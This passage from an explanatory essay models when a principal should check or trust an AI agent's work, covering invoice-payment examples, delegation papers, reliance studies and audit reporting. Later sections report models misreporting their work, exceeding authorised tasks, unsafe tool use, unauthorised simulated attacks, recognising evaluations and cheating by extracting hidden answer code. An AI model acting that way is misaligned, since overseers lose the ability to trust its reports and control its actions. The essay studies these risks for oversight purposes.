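| 70% | 3.2% | 21.6% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 42.1% |

The range of failure rates that justifies checking narrows as the check costs more, and it disappears at a cost of 6.3. The director should then delegate without checks at failure rates up to 10% and keep the work at higher rates. False alarms also narrow the range. If the clerk also stopped 5% of good payments, and the firm lost the gain on each, the range would run from 3.9% to 20.5%.

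She can also apply the rule to each payment. With a failure rate of 2%, the average payment isn't worth checking, but a payment that could lose the firm more than about 143 is, because 0.7 × 0.02 × 143 is about 2. If all payments were alike, checking half of them would give her the average of the expected values of checking all and checking none, so she would do better to choose whichever of those is higher. She might still check a random sample to keep her estimate of f up to date, or to deter an agent that responds to penalties.

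### When the person who checks does not bear the loss

So far the clerk has checked whatever the director wanted checked. Now suppose the clerk decides for himself. He values the effort of a check at 2 and the harm to him from a bad payment, in reprimands and extra work, at only 20. He will check only if 0.7 × 20 × f is more than 2, which requires a failure rate f above 14.3%. At 12%, he skips the checks, and the firm loses 2 per payment instead of gaining 3.6.

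Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this gap between a worker and the institution that employs him. The worker chooses the probability d of giving a task to an AI and the effort s that he puts into checking its output. If he finds an error, he redoes the task himself. Let w be his own success rate, m the AI's, and c the share of the AI's errors that he catches. The probability of success is

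(1 − d)w + d[m + (1 − m)cw].

The part in square brackets covers delegated tasks. Either the AI succeeds, or it fails and the worker notices and then succeeds himself. If doing the task costs him e and checking costs him v, his expected cost is

(1 − d)e + d[v + (1 − m)ce].

The general version adds the AI's running cost, which is zero in the example. The catch rate c rises with effort, but each extra unit of effort raises it by less.

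In the default example, the worker succeeds on 75% of tasks and the AI on 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure. Doing the task costs him between 0 and 5, depending on how efficient he is, and checking costs him s. His catch rate is 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), where α is his checking ability, from 0 to 1. The institution gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30% of the worker's cost.

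At any given level of checking, the worker's payoff is linear in d, how often he delegates, so he does best by delegating always or never. That leaves him three sensible choices: do the work himself, delegate with checks, or delegate without them. A tiny difference in ability can change which one is best for him.

Suppose a worker's checking ability is 0.1, too low for checking to be worth his effort. Delegating lowers the chance of success by ten percentage points, so he loses 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 but saves the cost of doing the task. If that cost is 1.35, he does the task himself, and if it is 1.45, he delegates without checking. His payoff is almost the same in both cases, but the institution's drops from about 7.1 to 4.9 when he delegates, because it loses 0.1 × 26 = 2.6 from the lower success rate and recovers only 30% of his saving.

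The payoffs for a worker whose own work costs him 2 show who gains from the AI:

| Worker's situation | Best choice | Catch rate | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Do the work | – | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| AI, checking ability 0.1 | Delegate without checks | 0% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, checking ability 0.2 | Delegate with light checks | 8% | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| AI, checking ability 0.5 | Delegate with checks | 42% | 3.6 | 7.5 |
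| AI, checking ability 1 | Delegate with checks | 59% | 4.1 | 8.6 |

The AI makes the worker better off in every row, but it makes the institution better off only if the worker is good at checking. Huang and colleagues prove this pattern assuming that the institution has more at stake in a success than the worker, after allowing for its share of his costs, and that better checkers catch at least as many errors as worse ones when each chooses how much effort to spend. The AI then raises the institution's payoff exactly when the worker's checking ability exceeds a threshold, which depends on how easily he can do the task himself.

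If the institution requires a payoff of at least 6.4, this worker qualifies without AI, but with AI he doesn't qualify if his checking ability is 0.1 or 0.2. A less efficient worker, whose own work costs him 4, yields a payoff of 6.3 without AI, which falls just short of the requirement. With AI and a checking ability of 0.5, he yields 6.9 and qualifies.

### Why better tools can make the result worse

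A more accurate AI can leave the institution worse off. Suppose a worker's payoff falls by 1 when he does the work himself, and his checking ability is 0.1. With an AI that succeeds on 65% of tasks, he does the work himself, and the institution's payoff is 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, it is good enough for him to delegate without checking but still worse than he is, so the institution's payoff falls to 6.2.

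Better checking can also slightly hurt the institution. If the same worker's checking ability rises from 0.35 to 0.36, he switches from doing the work himself to delegating with checks, and the institution's payoff falls from 7.2 to about 7.0. More training would eventually reverse this loss.

An institution that can observe checking could pay for it. Huang and colleagues try a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort and find that more workers check and fewer workers reduce the institution's payoff. For the worker in the table with a checking ability of 0.2, the reward raises the catch rate from 8% to 18%. It also raises the institution's payoff, net of the reward, from 5.4 to 5.8, still well below the 6.9 it had without AI. The director could also pay for checks, but she would need evidence that the clerk had examined each payment, because clicking "approve" takes no effort.

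### How far the result holds

Huang and colleagues change the model's assumptions one at a time. The gap between what suits the worker and what suits the institution survives every change:

| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Delegating more of the work has a rising extra cost | Some workers delegate only part of it, so the jump becomes gradual |
| Workers have limited time | More of them delegate without checking, and the institution loses more often |
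| Workers think the AI succeeds 70% of the time, not 65% | More harmful delegation |
| Workers think it succeeds 60% of the time | Fewer losses, but also fewer gains |
| Tasks vary in difficulty | The boundaries between choices blur |
| Redoing a failed task costs 20% less | Almost no change |

The result also holds when the worker checks in several rounds, when output varies in quality by degrees, and when the first bit of checking catches little or is burdensome. The sudden jump disappears in some of these versions, so the director can rely more on the finding that the clerk may check less than she would want.

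Huang and colleagues show how an institution might estimate the model's quantities, using records of clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without an AI. They examine 38 cases read by one clinician and count a case as a success only if the reading matches the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded on 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, and the AI alone succeeded on 36.8%. They estimate from these figures that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors, and conclude that this clinician should work without the AI.

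Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a test of the model, and the sample is too small to be a test. The percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 cases out of 38, so the estimated catch rate depends on a single extra success. They also left out cases where a clinician overrode a correct AI answer, about 4.9% of the total, because the model assumes that checkers never raise false alarms. The recorded time per case was longer with the AI than without it, and their calculation shows a time saving only after they subtract an estimate of the time spent entering results.

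The model covers one worker and one task. It leaves out learning and the possibility that a worker who delegates for years gets worse at the task and at spotting errors in it.

### Paying to verify what the agent reports

In another line of theory, which goes back to Robert Townsend's 1979 paper on "costly state verification", the principal controls the checks and the agent may lie about what it has seen. The paper concerns contracts where one party sees the result and the other must pay to verify it. The standard example is a loan, where the lender can't see the borrower's profits. If the borrower owes a fixed sum, the lender needs to inspect the accounts only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay, because a borrower who pays in full gains nothing by lying about profits.

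The director could use the same idea to reduce checking. She could let the agent pay any bill that ordinary software confirms is an exact match for its order, and have the clerk check only the bills where the agent gives a reason for paying a different amount. Like any checks meant to deter, these would have to continue even after a long run of honest exceptions.

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies how a principal should choose among several options when the agent knows what each is worth to her but has its own preferences. She can pay to inspect any option, choose one without inspecting it, or pay a fixed cost to consult the agent, which may lie.

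Suppose the director has offers from 20 software suppliers. Each has a 5% chance of saving her 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, and inspecting an offer costs 10. Inspecting them herself isn't worthwhile, since each inspection finds a saving worth only 5 on average. If she picks an offer blindly, she expects to gain 5. But she could ask the agent to propose one offer, inspect it, and accept it only if it saves 100. At least one offer is good with 64% probability, so she expects to gain 0.64 × 90, or about 58. The agent may choose the good offer that it likes best, but it gains nothing by proposing a bad one. This assumes that the agent proposes nothing when every offer is bad.

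If an inspection cost 100 instead, this procedure would be worth nothing, and she should pick an offer without inspecting it. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that neither inspecting without the agent nor always inspecting the agent's proposal is reliably close to the best policy. Their main theorem is that the better of two simple policies always achieves at least a third of what the best policy would, provided that consulting the agent is free. One policy is to inspect a single proposal and accept it if its value, minus the cost of inspection, is high enough. The other is to take the option with the highest average value without inspection.

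The simple rule is guaranteed at least a third of the best policy's expected value, and in some cases it gets little more. Suppose two options each have a 1% chance of being worth 100 and cost nothing to inspect, while another is always worth 1. The best policy is to inspect the two uncertain options and take the certain one if both are worthless, for an expected value of 2.97. The simple rule takes an option worth 1 on average, about a third as much.

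The guarantee is weaker if consulting the agent has a cost. For example, it falls to a quarter if the cost is a quarter of what the principal could expect from the best option after paying to inspect it. Hajiaghayi and colleagues have no general guarantee for an intermediate range of costs, and they do not consider policies that inspect at random. They show that finding the exact best policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

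### Contracts with a second opinion

The principal could also tie the vendor's pay to the result of a check. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies a buyer who can't see how much effort a supplier has made. She sees a cheap first signal and can pay for a second opinion on the same work. In the paper's example, a firm buys computer code from an AI service and can't tell whether the service used its best model or a cheaper one. The firm can check almost for free whether the code compiles, and can pay an expert to read it. The contract states in advance which first signals will lead to a second opinion and what the firm will pay the service after each result.

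Finding the best such contract is NP-hard in general, but there are fast methods for two important cases. In one, the supplier has only a few possible actions. For example, if the supplier chooses among three models, at least one best contract requires a second opinion after no more than two of the possible first signals. In the other, the second opinion is an independent repeat of the first, and better results are always stronger evidence of greater effort.

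Garbuz and colleagues also show that the cost of checking can cancel out a deal's entire benefit. Suppose good work costs the supplier 1 and is worth 2 to the buyer, bad work costs nothing and is worth nothing, and the first signal reveals nothing. If the buyer trusted the supplier, they would share a gain of 1. Without trust, the buyer must spend 1 on a second opinion and pay 1 for good work, so she gains nothing.

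Random checks appear to solve this. The buyer could check 10% of the work and pay 10 whenever a check finds it good, and nothing otherwise. The supplier still expects 1 for good work, while the buyer's average cost of checking falls to 0.1, so she gains 0.9. If she checks 1% and pays 100, she gains 0.99. She can always do slightly better by checking less and paying more, so no contract is best. Garbuz and colleagues point out that such contracts are impractical, because the buyer might have to make an enormous payment and the supplier would almost never get paid. A best contract exists again if she can't promise a checking rate in advance, or if she isn't allowed to pay more after a check than without one.

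These contracts work only if the supplier responds to money, so the director would use hers with the vendor rather than the model.

### Why the agent's own errors need a separate record

When the clerk corrects the agent's work, the firm has two failure rates, one before correction and one after. Suppliers and the bank notice only the second. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, argues that decisions about the agent's authority should depend on the first. If the agent's own success rate is r and reviewers catch and correct a share c of its errors, the corrected success rate is

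r + (1 − r)c.

In one of Azevedo's examples, the agent succeeds on 66.7% of tasks and the reviewers catch 70% of its errors, so the success rate after correction is 90%. Anyone who judges the agent by that rate will overestimate its competence by 35%, an effect Azevedo calls masking.

Masking could lead the director to drop checks she needs. Suppose the agent fails on 10.5% of payments and the clerk catches 70% of these failures. Only 3.15% of payments then go wrong. If she mistakes this for the agent's own failure rate, she will think the agent is just below the 3.2% cutoff for checking and stop the checks. Her expected value per payment would fall from a gain of 4.1 to a loss of 0.5.

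Good reviewers can also hide the fact that an agent is getting worse. Suppose the agent's failure rate doubles from 5% to 10% after an update, while the clerk, who has learned its habits, raises his catch rate from 70% to 85%. The share of payments that are still wrong after his review stays at 1.5%, so the director would see no change until the clerk was away and more errors got through. To avoid this, the firm should save each payment as the agent prepared it, along with the clerk's changes. It can then estimate the agent's own failure rate, allowing for errors the clerk missed.

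### When there are too few reviewers

Azevedo also derives the smallest share of outputs that reviewers must check to reach a target. If the target success rate is t, the share is

(t − r) / [(1 − r)c].

If an agent succeeds on 55% of tasks and reviewers catch 65% of the errors in the outputs they check, they must check at least 85% of outputs to reach a target success rate of 80%. If the agent's success rate fell below about 43%, they would miss the target even if they checked everything. These figures are theoretical and do not measure how much real reviewers can handle. They also depend on the catch rate staying the same however many outputs people review.

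The director needs to know how much work the clerk can check before she decides how much to delegate. Suppose the firm has 500 payments a day, the agent fails on 12%, and the clerk has time to check 250. If she delegates only the 250 he can check, she gains about 890 a day. If she delegates all 500, she loses 2 on each unchecked payment, and her gain falls to about 390. If the firm had 695 payments a day and she delegated them all, the losses would cancel the gain.

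The clerk could instead spend half as long on each payment and check all 500. This is worthwhile if his catch rate stays above about 44%. In one of the formulas that Huang and colleagues use, each extra unit of effort reduces the share of missed errors by the same factor. Halving the effort would then lower the catch rate from 70% to 45%, and the director would gain about 940 a day, slightly more than with 250 careful checks. If the clerk were tired and caught only 40%, she would gain 660. She should therefore measure his catch rate at the faster pace before relying on it, perhaps by adding some known bad payments.

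If payments differ, the clerk should first check those where a check prevents the largest expected loss. For example, the clerk should check a payment with a 2% chance of failure and a possible loss of 900 before one with a 12% chance and a possible loss of 90, because checking the first saves 12.6 on average, while checking the second saves 7.6.

An automatic screen could help choose which payments to check. Suppose a model flags 80% of bad payments and 2% of good ones, and the clerk still catches 70% of the bad payments he checks. The model would flag about 57 of the 500 payments, and 48 of those would be bad. If the clerk checked only the flagged payments, the director could delegate all 500 and gain about 1,900 a day. About 2.7% of the unflagged payments would be bad, which is below the 3.2% at which checking becomes worthwhile. But if the screen runs on the same model as the agent, it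 may miss the same forgeries the agent does, so the clerk should still check a random sample of the payments it passes.

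## Do people and organisations follow the evidence?

Under the threshold rule, the director should let the agent pay invoices once the evidence makes her more than 90% confident in it. She over-relies on the agent if she delegates on weaker evidence, and under-relies on it if she keeps the work despite stronger evidence.

A bad outcome alone doesn't prove that she relied on the agent too much or too little. If the agent passes her audit, she is 95% confident in it and right to delegate, but one time in 20 it will be untrustworthy and she will lose 90. If she skips the audit and delegates at 80% confidence, she relies on the agent too much, even though it will be trustworthy four times in five. At 80% confidence she is right to keep the work with the clerk, even if the clerk then misses a forged bill.

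Researchers often define over-reliance and under-reliance by outcome. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), over-reliance means accepting incorrect AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time and its user can't tell which answers are wrong. She does best to accept every answer, but by this definition she over-relies in five cases out of 100.

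Outcomes are more useful when there are many, because a researcher can compare a person's results with those of a simple rule. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Participants followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice in 61.8% of trials when they saw only the AI's overall answer, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of input. Always following the advice would have scored 75%, so participants lost more by rejecting good advice than they gained by rejecting bad advice. By the evidence-based definition, they under-relied only if they had reason to think the AI was that accurate.

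### Stated accuracy and observed mistakes

In experiments published in 2019, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach told people how accurate a prediction model had been on test data, and later showed them how accurate it was on the cases they were judging. Both figures affected how often people switched to the model's prediction, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the observed accuracy.

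People who are told how accurate an AI is may still rely on it much less than that accuracy justifies. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. Participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8%. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as on earlier ones, participants who always copied it would have scored about 76%, so the group achieved about a third of the possible improvement. Explanations then raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 48.8%. The reported test statistics imply a small sample of about 27 participants.

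How much a few observed mistakes should outweigh an agent's test result depends on whether the test resembled the real work. Suppose the director delegates after reading that the agent failed one of 80 trial payments, and then sees two bad payments in the first ten. If the trial payments were a fair sample, she should pool the two records. With a uniform prior, three failures in 90 give an expected failure rate of 4/92, or 4.3%. This is below her limit of 10%, so withdrawing the agent would be under-reliance.

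But an agent with that test record would do this badly on ten similar payments only about 3% of the time, so she has some reason to suspect that her real invoices are harder than the trial ones. If she counts only the ten real payments, the expected failure rate is 3/12, or 25%, and she should stop using the agent. A researcher who knew only that she dropped the agent after two mistakes couldn't tell whether she had overreacted.

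### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

A principal can depart from the evidence by misjudging the agent or by acting against her own judgement. Suppose the evidence after an audit supports 95% confidence, and the threshold is 90%:

| Director's own confidence | What she does | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | Delegates | None |
| 85% | Keeps the work | Wrong belief |
| 95% | Keeps the work | Wrong choice |
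| 85% | Delegates | Both, but they cancel out |

A clearer audit report might help a director who is wrongly only 85% confident in the agent, but it won't help one who is 95% confident and still refuses to delegate. To tell them apart, a researcher must observe the director's decision and also ask how confident she is and what is at stake for her. If the loss would hurt her more than the figure of 90 suggests, refusing at 95% may not be an error. Similarly, a clerk who skips checks because the firm bears the loss may understand the evidence well.

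People can misjudge the alternative to the AI. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI recommendations they should have accepted. The director could similarly overrate her clerk's work. She would then set her threshold too high and might keep work that she should delegate.

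People also judge an AI by unreliable signs. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites experiments by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 people. Longer explanations made them more confident in an AI's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), earlier research found that people notice whether a language model's answers are consistent more than whether they are correct. An invoice agent that misreads a supplier's currency in the same way every month could therefore seem dependable.

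Others don't collect evidence that is available to them. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study of medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts significantly less and performed worse. It also cites research in which some users hesitated to accept predictions that were substantially more accurate than people's own. These errors run in opposite directions, so the director could not correct both by always trusting agents a little more or a little less.

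### Does showing uncertainty help?

Studies reviewed in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* found that telling people how uncertain an AI is can make them rely on it less. This improves decisions only if people become more cautious mainly where the AI is wrong.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) provides an indirect test. On questions where an AI had low confidence, people saw its two most likely answers. Their accuracy was 17.4 percentage points above the baseline when the AI was right and 5.3 points above it when the AI was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. They adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

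If the director treated such a person's approval as an audit, its catch rate would be 39% and its false-alarm rate 23%. With that many false alarms, she would need a catch rate of about 66% to break even, so the approval would be worth nothing. A clerk who knows the firm's suppliers may do far better than people answering questions that were difficult for the AI, but she would have to measure his catch rate to know. Two candidate answers also convey doubt less precisely than a probability does, and a more informative display might help more.

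### Students and an agent that acts

In these experiments, the AI only gave answers. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied how 20 computer science undergraduates reacted to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can change files, run commands and send messages. Each student used it for five tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and reversibility, then rated it from 1 to 5 on several questions. These are the average ratings for how well it did, how much the students trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting:

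| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible? | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
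| Check an assignment before submission | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to approve the email much more than any other task, and the difference was statistically significant in every comparison. The submission check had the highest stakes but received ratings similar to those of the low-stakes tasks. Pochampally and colleagues label it irreversible, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check that file before submitting anything. This fits the threshold rule, because the relevant loss is the one the agent can cause before anyone can stop it.

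All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. Pochampally and colleagues call it "delegation regret" when a user regrets that an agent acted without approval, even though it did the work well. One student had told the agent to send the email but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

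This regret doesn't show that the students over-relied on the agent. The researchers assigned the tasks, so the students did not choose what to delegate, and the study measured ratings, not choices based on test results. Wanting a preview is not under-reliance either. Suppose reading an email takes a minute, a bad one takes an hour to put right, and the reader catches 70% of bad ones. Reading every email then saves time if more than about 2.4% are bad.

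The study can't show which feature of the email task mattered most. Sending the email was irreversible, but another person would also see it, and the students rated the agent's work on it lowest. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The regret was partly a reaction to this version of OpenClaw, which sends emails without showing them to the user first.

### Firms that rely on automated tests

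Firms face the director's decision when they consider letting an agent change live systems without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 75% in July and 56% in August either allowed some changes on automated test results alone or were working to allow them within a year. In August, 32% already allowed them, for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

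The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations with autonomous agents, so sampling error alone could move the 56% by about nine points either way. The two surveys also had separate, self-selected groups of respondents, made up of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The share fell from 88% to 61% even among respondents with the final say on buying AI, so the larger proportion of such respondents in August (53%, up from 44%) doesn't explain the overall fall. The surveys are reasonable evidence that caution grew among VentureBeat's respondents, but weaker evidence about firms in general.

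Respondents had some reason for caution. Of those whose organisations test AI before release, 61% said that in the past year an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then caused a failure that affected customers. But this figure includes any organisation with at least one such failure, so it doesn't measure how often the tests are wrong. A firm that releases 47 agents or features a year, each with a 2% chance of failing in this way, has a 61% chance of at least one failure.

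Firms also see only some of their tests' mistakes. They hear from customers when a test passes a bad agent, but if a test fails a good one, they never learn how well it would have worked. Experience could therefore make them more cautious than the full evidence would justify.

The surveys don't show whether respondents became more cautious because they lost confidence in the tests, became more worried about losses, or had some other reason. Meanwhile, the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. A firm can sensibly test more while trusting its agents less, since an audit is most useful when confidence is close to the threshold for delegating.

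### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking, and sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe.

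Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles.

Users might disagree about such a trade-off if they weigh overstepping differently. In an invented example, an old agent completes 90 of 100 jobs properly, leaves nine unfinished and oversteps its authority in one. A new agent completes 97, leaves one unfinished and oversteps in two. If a completed job gains 10, an unfinished one gains nothing and overstepping loses 90, the old agent is worth more, at 810 against 790. If overstepping loses only 45, the new agent is worth more, at 880 against 855.

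Outsiders don't have the real figures for GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name. The press accounts give no scores, numbers of runs or pass marks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers tests of the earlier model, has sections on obeying restrictions and avoiding deception, but it isn't publicly known whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed those same tests.

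Outsiders therefore can't judge how much worse the model was, or whether the difference could have been chance. Doing worse than a predecessor also doesn't show that a model is unacceptable, or that the predecessor is safe. Mint reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute. The tests clearly mattered to OpenAI, since it gave up a planned release after seeing the results. But this doesn't show that the decision was right, and because the public never used the withheld model, no one can learn from ordinary use whether the tests raised a false alarm.

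OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

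Similar scores suggest to thezvi that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. The models could also just behave similarly, but greater evaluation awareness does make the scores weaker evidence of behaviour in real use. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model reported its own work poorly. Without comparable results for that model, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra had a milder form of the problem or OpenAI accepted more of it.

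OpenAI suggests that developers tell GPT-6.2 Astra to check with the user before taking irreversible or destructive actions, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. The students wanted this confirmation step. For large payments, the payment system should enforce it, as with a spending cap.

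## How should an audit's reliability be reported?

Outsiders could not judge OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra because they had no scores, numbers of runs or pass marks. The invoice director would be in the same position if her vendor told her only that the agent had "passed our safety audit". A pass should raise her confidence in the agent from 80% to 95% if the audit has the error rates she assumed, but only to 88% if it catches half of untrustworthy agents, and not at all if it fails good and bad agents equally often. The vendor could truthfully make the same claim in all three cases, but her confidence would exceed her threshold only in the first.

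### What the decision requires

A useful report gives the director what she needs to update her confidence and to work out her gain and loss.

| Contents of the report | Why the director needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim tested | An agent that gets every sum right may still exceed its authority |
| The version, instructions and permissions tested | A new version may fail more often, and wider permissions raise the possible loss |
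| The number of tasks and their source | A clean record on regular suppliers is no evidence about new ones |
| The catch rate and false-alarm rate, and how the auditor measured them | She can't update on a pass without both |
| An interval for each rate | A catch rate of 80% might really be 50%, which would make the audit worthless to her |
| What the auditor could see | An auditor who sees only what the vendor selects can miss what it hides |
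| When the result lapses | The agent and its work will change |

An exact claim can still cover too little. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An audit of the invoice agent could similarly check the amounts it pays but not whom it pays.

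*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "assurance levels" that show how far an auditor relied on the company's word. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper describes the lowest level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. The director should therefore assume that a vendor determined to deceive its auditor might succeed, and lower her estimate of the catch rate.

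Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true, since a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For the invoice agent, a new model or a higher spending limit would immediately void the audit's findings. An expiry date is still useful because the director may not notice a gradual change in her invoices.

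### Error bars

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urges people who test language models to publish a standard error with every score. It also advises them to account for groups of related questions, which can make the true standard error more than three times as large as one calculated as if the questions were independent. These recommendations address chance in the choice of questions, but not mistakes by a model that grades the answers.

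Fiedler finds that testers still commonly publish such a judge's raw scores without a correction or a confidence interval. He recommends that they report how well the judge tells good work from bad for each model it grades, and that their intervals account for random variation in both the test set and the human-labelled calibration set. Testers can calculate these intervals with a bootstrap, in which they redraw both sets at random many times, allowing repeats, recalculate the corrected score each time, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

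The second source of error can matter more than the first. In the earlier example, a judge flagged 3% of 1,000 transcripts, and correcting for its errors gave a failure rate of 1.3%. If the tester allows only for chance in those 1,000 transcripts, the 95% interval runs from zero to 2.6%. Allowing also for chance in the 250 labelled transcripts used to measure the judge's errors raises the upper end to about 4%. A cautious principal with a limit of 3% would then refuse to delegate, though the narrower interval would have led them to accept.

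### A model statement

An auditor could give the director everything in the table in one paragraph:

> On 2 November 2026 we audited version 4.2 of the invoice agent, which was authorized to pay existing suppliers up to 5,000 per bill. We tested whether it diverts money, and it passed. The same audit failed 40 of 50 agents in which we had planted this fault (80%; 95% interval 66% to 90%) and 10 of 200 in which we had not (5%; 2% to 9%). We also ran 80 trial payments, chosen at random from last year's bills. Two clerks checked them all and found one mistake, which puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 5.8%. We read the agent's full logs but did not see its training data. The vendor paid us, commissioned no other audit of this version, and removed nothing from this statement. The result lapses on 2 May 2027, or earlier if the model, its instructions, memory or permissions change.

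The director can put these numbers straight into Bayes' rule. With the central estimates, her confidence rises to 95%. With the least favourable ends of the two intervals (a catch rate of 66% and a false-alarm rate of 9%), it rises to 91%, which is still enough to delegate. She also knows that the catch rate comes from planted faults and may not hold for natural ones.

The auditor should report how often the audit is wrong, not that the agent is "95% likely to be trustworthy". The 95% depends on the director's prior, and a reader who starts at 50% should reach only 83% on the same evidence. Given the audit's error rates, each reader can apply her own prior and stakes.

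Few auditors could complete this statement today. The auditing games described earlier included at most three clean models each, far too few to measure a false-alarm rate. Such an auditor should write "not measured", so that the director at least knows the pass gives her no definite reason to change her prior.

### When the developer publishes only the passes

Accurate reports can still mislead if the developer chooses which ones to release. Suppose a developer commissions three independent audits of the invoice agent, each with the usual error rates, and publishes a pass if it gets one. A trustworthy agent will almost certainly pass at least once. An untrustworthy agent will do so with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. After seeing a published pass, the director's confidence should be

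0.8 × 0.9999 / (0.8 × 0.9999 + 0.2 × 0.488) = 89.1%.

This is below her threshold, so the published pass is worthless to her. The table shows how the number of audits changes the result.

| Audits commissioned | Confidence after a published pass | Value if the developer publishes any pass | Value if it publishes every result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 91.7% | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 89.1% | 0 | 6.7 |
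| 10 | 81.8% | 0 | 8.0 |

Under selective publication, more testing helps only the developer. If the director takes the pass published from three audits at face value, she will expect to gain 5 by delegating but will lose about 0.9 on average.

She may not know how many audits took place. If she thinks one and three are equally likely, acting on a published pass is still worth 1.6 on average. She should ignore the pass only if she is more than about 84% sure that there were three audits.

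Developers could solve the problem by registering each audit publicly before it starts, so that readers could treat a missing result as a probable fail. A company can also select results by hiring another auditor when it dislikes the first one's verdict. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to prevent this.

A milder form of selection was possible in a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without people's knowledge or permission. Any participant could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when the findings looked bad. METR disclosed that participants could leave this way, so readers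 can at least allow for it.

### One evaluation, three results

A tester can publish every run and still choose the result by deciding how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated its 50% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts:

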